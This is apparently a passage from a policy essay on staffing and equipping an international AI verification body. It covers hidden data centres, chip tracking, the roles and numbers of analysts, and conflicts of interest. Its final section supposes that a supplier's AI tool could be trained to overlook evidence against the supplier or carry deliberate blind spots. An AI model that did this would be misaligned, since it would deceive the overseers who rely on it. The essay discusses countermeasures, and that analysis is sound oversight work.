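The task will also get harder. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites a 2023 estimate of about 500 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, which is probably too low by now. It also notes that chips' performance per watt rises by a factor of about 1.6 each year. At that rate, computing that needs 10 megawatts today would need about 2.4 megawatts in three years, which is as much as many ordinary buildings use.

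A cheater could also divide the work among small sites. If each of 20 sites had an independent 10% chance of being found, the body would have an 88% chance of finding at least one. If each had a 2% chance, that would fall to 33%. Splitting the work can therefore help a good deal to hide it, but doesn't guarantee that it stays hidden.

Analysts can instead track who owns the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Another 1.1 million were in China. The remaining 3.4 million belonged to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Those chips could fill more than 300 sites with 10,000 chips each, so it would matter even if unknown owners held only a small fraction of them.

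People who favour an agreement disagree about how well a state could cheat. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that wants to halt work on AI far more capable than humans, argues that supplier audits, satellite and power analysis, inspections and whistleblowers would together make a large project hard to hide. The AI Futures Project, which has published its own model of covert projects, is less sure. In *Additional research for Plan A*, it says that many of its staff had different intuitions and that it is still substantially uncertain.

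Experience with nuclear weapons supports both views. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023), mature verification systems have had no known major failures, but their weaker predecessors did have them, and early IAEA safeguards repeatedly missed undeclared facilities. A new AI verification body would probably resemble those predecessors for some years.

### Who does what in the proposals of 2025 and 2026

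*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from RAND, an American research organisation, gives the most detailed division of labour. It describes six layers of verification. One uses security features built into the chips. Two use separate devices, which either copy the data passing between chips or measure things like power use. The other three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. It treats satellite images and open-source information only as supplements, because a determined state could evade them.

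Three other proposals differ mainly in emphasis. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), from Oxford, proposes special verification hardware in data centres and a separate data centre, checked by all sides, that can analyse the results without exposing secrets. According to the paper, this is possible within a few years if governments make a serious effort. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), MIRI's draft, would have a coalition led by the United States and China limit training runs and track chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* catalogues methods, including some that only a spy agency could use. The table also draws on a comparison of eight proposals by Koopmanschap and Barten.

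| Proposal | Analysts | Inspectors | Chips and devices | National intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baker and colleagues | Images and open sources as supplements | Interviews, visits to suspect sites | Three of the six layers | One of the six layers |
| *Verification for International AI Governance* | Satellite images, power use | On-site inspection | Main method for data centres | Human sources |
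| *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* | Images, power use, illegal chip trade | Continuous presence where chips are kept | Tracking of chips and checks on their use | Human sources |
| *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* | Images, power grids, finance | Data centres and chip factories | Wide range of options | Spies, intercepted communications |

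Seven of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include on-site inspectors, and seven include a register of chip locations. Six use satellites, but only two use financial intelligence and only two would track where AI researchers work. The proposals focus more on stopping the misuse of monitored chips than on finding hidden ones.

This emphasis makes sense for a mature system, but the chip-based measures aren't ready. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around them until engineers solve a long list of problems. An AI verification body would therefore depend more on inspectors, whistleblowers and analysts in its first few years than the proposals suggest. Baker and colleagues also point out that there may be fewer useful whistleblowers if AI systems take over more of the work of building AI.

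An international body would have no spies or spy satellites of its own, so it would have to accept information from governments and test it, as the IAEA does. Baker and colleagues see this as a disadvantage of using a third party instead of letting states check each other, though states may trust a third party more with their secrets.

Governments could start on some of this before agreeing on any limits. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommends that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures.

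### Objections to an IAEA for AI

Some critics doubt that better monitoring would solve the main problem. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040. The plan seeks declarations and new monitoring equipment for about 99% of the world's AI computing capacity, although many of the essential systems don't exist yet. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman argues that such verification could never be "trustless", because each state would still have to trust the initial declarations, the inspectors, the standards of evidence and the bodies that settle disputes, and believe that its rival wasn't using inspections to spy.

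He is right about this, but the same is true of nuclear safeguards, which most states have accepted for decades. His point about spying is the most serious for AI, since a model stolen during an inspection could be worth billions of dollars. He also argues that monitoring can't give a state a reason to stay in an agreement when its leaders or the technology change, and hiring more analysts wouldn't help with that.

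Other objections concern the IAEA itself. Von Knebel's *Case Study*, written to draw lessons for AI, lists the weaknesses of safeguards: states join voluntarily, the agency has little power to punish violations, the process is open to political pressure, and reforms have tended to follow failures. An AI agreement would probably share all of these weaknesses.

Von Knebel also stresses that safeguards are built around counting material, and here the comparison with AI becomes weaker. Inspectors can count chips much as they count fuel assemblies, but copying a model, unlike removing uranium, leaves the original in place. A laboratory can find uranium particles years after a state has cleared a site, while a finished training run may leave only computer records that its owner can delete. The amount of uranium needed for a bomb changes little, but developers keep finding ways to get the same capability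 from less computing, so an AI verification body would need experts to advise governments when a computing limit had become too high.

### The analysts' roles

The IAEA and the OPCW already employ people for several of the jobs that an AI verification body would need to fill.

| Role | Main task | IAEA or OPCW counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Imagery | Monitor known sites and check suspected ones | IAEA imagery unit |
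| Energy and construction | Estimate power, judge building plans and dates | Partial: IAEA analysts study cooling and power supplies |
| Chip trade | Trace chips and the machines that make them | IAEA trade analysts |
| Technical literature and code | Look for signs of undeclared research | IAEA for literature, none for code |
| Corporate finance | Find out who owns and pays for a site | Partial: IAEA procurement analysis |
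| Languages | Read local permits, news and job advertisements | Both, with gaps at the IAEA |
| Machine-learning evaluation | Test models and check declared training runs | None |
| Evidence handling | Record where material came from and who held it | Both, especially the OPCW's investigation teams |
| Data security | Protect states' and companies' secrets | Both |

In a hypothetical case, an imagery analyst notices rows of new cooling units beside a building that a state describes as a parcel warehouse. An energy specialist identifies the type of cooling and estimates 90 megawatts of IT power. If each chip draws 1,000 watts and other computer equipment adds 74% to that, a figure Epoch AI uses for some servers, the building could support about 52,000 chips.

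The trade analyst can now look for a purchase of roughly 50,000 chips, or many smaller purchases that add up to that number. Very few companies make the most advanced chips, their memory or the machines that print them, so this is easier than it sounds. The finance analyst can start from the data centre's cost. Epoch AI puts the price at about $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, so this one would have cost around $3.4 billion. If the registered owner is a delivery company with sales of $50 million a year, somebody else must have paid for it.

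A colleague who reads the local language finds job advertisements for cooling technicians at the same address. *AML for AI as a verification mechanism*, an admittedly rough proposal, suggests linking such advertisements with data on electricity, water and construction. But most of the databases it names are American, and the states that most need watching may publish nothing similar. The literature analyst looks for papers and shared code that mention large computing clusters in the area. Together, these findings give inspectors good reasons to ask for a visit, though they don't show what the chips are for.

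The machine-learning evaluators would start work once the body had access. They might rerun part of a declared training run to see whether it gives the same result, or test whether a model can do something the treaty forbids. The nearest equivalents at the existing agencies are the laboratories that analyse samples. Unlike a dust sample, which has little commercial value, a company's newest model may be its most valuable possession, so the evaluators would often have to work on the company's premises or on computers that both sides had checked. Baker and colleagues suggest limiting how much detail evaluators get back from each test, at the extreme to a yes or no.

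Handling evidence includes protecting the people it comes from, as well as keeping records. A whistleblower's message or a photograph from an employee's social media account could lead to that person losing their job or suffering worse harm. *Navigating Ethical Dilemmas in Open Source Information Analysis*, a paper written for an IAEA symposium, proposes a code of ethics for analysts in verification organisations. An AI verification body could adopt a similar code.

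None of these analysts could monitor small-scale use. A software engineer interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* (2026) said an AI agent running on a home computer leaves the same traces as its owner. The engineer considered such small local models "really not that smart", so an agreement might reasonably leave them out.

### How many analysts?

The number of imagery analysts the body needs depends on how many sites they watch, how often they check each one and how long each check takes. Suppose they watch 300 sites and check each 12 times a year, and each check takes 6 hours, including the written report. The work then takes 21,600 hours a year. If each analyst has 1,500 hours a year for it after holidays, training and meetings, the body needs about 14 analysts.

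The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Hours a year | Analysts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21,600 | 14.4 |
| 96 sites, as in Epoch AI's database | 6,912 | 4.6 |
| 500 sites | 36,000 | 24.0 |
| A look every week | 93,600 | 62.4 |
| 2 hours a look | 7,200 | 4.8 |
| 1,200 working hours per analyst | 21,600 | 18.0 |

The number of staff needed depends most on how often analysts examine each site, but they don't need to examine every site equally often. In the same 21,600 hours, they could examine the 50 most important sites every week and the other 250 once every three months. They should usually examine sites under construction more often, since a finished data centre changes little on the outside.

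Checking 300 sites monthly would take 3,600 images a year, about twice as many as the IAEA acquired in 2023. The Federation of American Scientists says a recent high-resolution image costs from hundreds to several thousand dollars. The images would cost $1.8 million a year at $500 each, or $10.8 million at $3,000 each. Free, lower-resolution images would be enough for many of the checks.

The calculation leaves out the search for undeclared sites. If software picked out 2,000 suspicious buildings a year and an analyst spent three hours on each, the body would need another four people. If the treaty set a lower size limit and the software picked out 20,000, it would need 40. A low limit could therefore require more analysts than all the routine monitoring. Most of the search might be temporary, though. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if the body tracks every new chip from the factory,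 it mainly has to look for hidden chips made before the agreement began.

If 20 developers each submitted two models a year and each model took 300 hours to test, the body would need eight machine-learning evaluators to do the 12,000 hours of work. Having three people in each of the other seven roles, to allow for illness and holidays, would add 21. With 14 imagery analysts for monitoring and 4 for the search, the total is 47. At $200,000 each, including overheads, they would cost $9.4 million a year. All these figures are invented, and they exclude inspectors, managers and monitoring equipment. Based on them, though, analysts would probably be a small part of the cost of verifying an AI agreement.

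### Hiring from the companies under inspection

Salaries would make some roles harder to fill than others. The body could hire energy specialists from electricity companies and finance analysts from banks or tax authorities. But few people outside the leading AI companies have trained a very large model. Baker and colleagues counted 287 contributors named in the paper on OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 in the paper on Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 in the paper on Google DeepMind's Gemini, so there are enough qualified people to find eight evaluators. However, their employers can pay several times what a United Nations salary scale allows.

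The body could pay evaluators more than its other staff. This would be unpopular in an international organisation, but for eight people it would probably be worth the money. The body could also save money by borrowing experts from governments, as the IAEA does, but most governments that could lend such experts also have AI companies to protect.

An evaluator who used to work for an AI company may own shares in it. If the evaluator found that the company's new model broke the treaty, the company might lose billions of dollars and the evaluator part of their savings. New staff should therefore sell such shares before they start and stay off cases involving their old employer for several years. Former employees may also be biased against AI companies. Some leave because they think the work is dangerous, and a company could fairly object to being judged by them.

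These rules can leave a small team short of suitable evaluators. If three of the eight evaluators came from the same company, only the other five could examine its models, and those five would know its methods least well. Hiring no more than two evaluators from any one company would help.

An evaluator's judgment may be influenced as much by their next job as by their last one. If an AI verification body copied the IAEA's seven-year limit on employment, its evaluators would spend their last year or two looking for work, and the companies they inspected would be the obvious employers. The body could give these staff permanent contracts, or pay them for a year after they leave on condition that they don't join a company they have inspected.

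Evaluators' nationality adds another conflict, because most of the leading developers are American or Chinese and each government would suspect evaluators from the other country of spying. Pairing an American evaluator with a Chinese one, and adding a third from elsewhere, would at least make it harder for one person to hide or invent a result.

### Using AI tools made by the same companies

Forty-seven analysts could not read everything relevant, so they would need AI tools to translate, search documents and compare images. The best tools may come from the companies the body is checking. If an analyst sent questions to such a company's online service, the company could learn which sites the body suspected, just as a satellite operator can from the body's orders for images. The company could also change the model without notice, and a tool that had worked well might start to miss things.

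A supplier might even train its model to overlook evidence against the supplier. If no company had done this, other states would still ask how the body knew.

Running a model on the body's own computers, without an internet connection, would stop the leaks and the unannounced changes. The body could do this with models that anyone can download, though these may be less capable than the best online services. The developer could still have built in deliberate blind spots before release. For important cases, analysts could give the same material to models from rival companies in different countries and look closely wherever the answers differed.

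The body should also test its tools with planted evidence, such as a fake permit or an altered image among thousands of genuine ones. Even a tool that catches all 100 planted examples could still miss about 3% of such cases in real use, and far more if a state cheated in a way the testers had not imagined.

Baker and colleagues suggest that AI systems might eventually do some of the evaluators' work. Unlike a human evaluator, an AI system could have its memory erased after studying a company's secrets. But they consider it unclear when AI systems will be capable and reliable enough. Until then, the body could use AI tools to prioritize what its analysts read, but a person should check the original evidence before the body accuses anyone.
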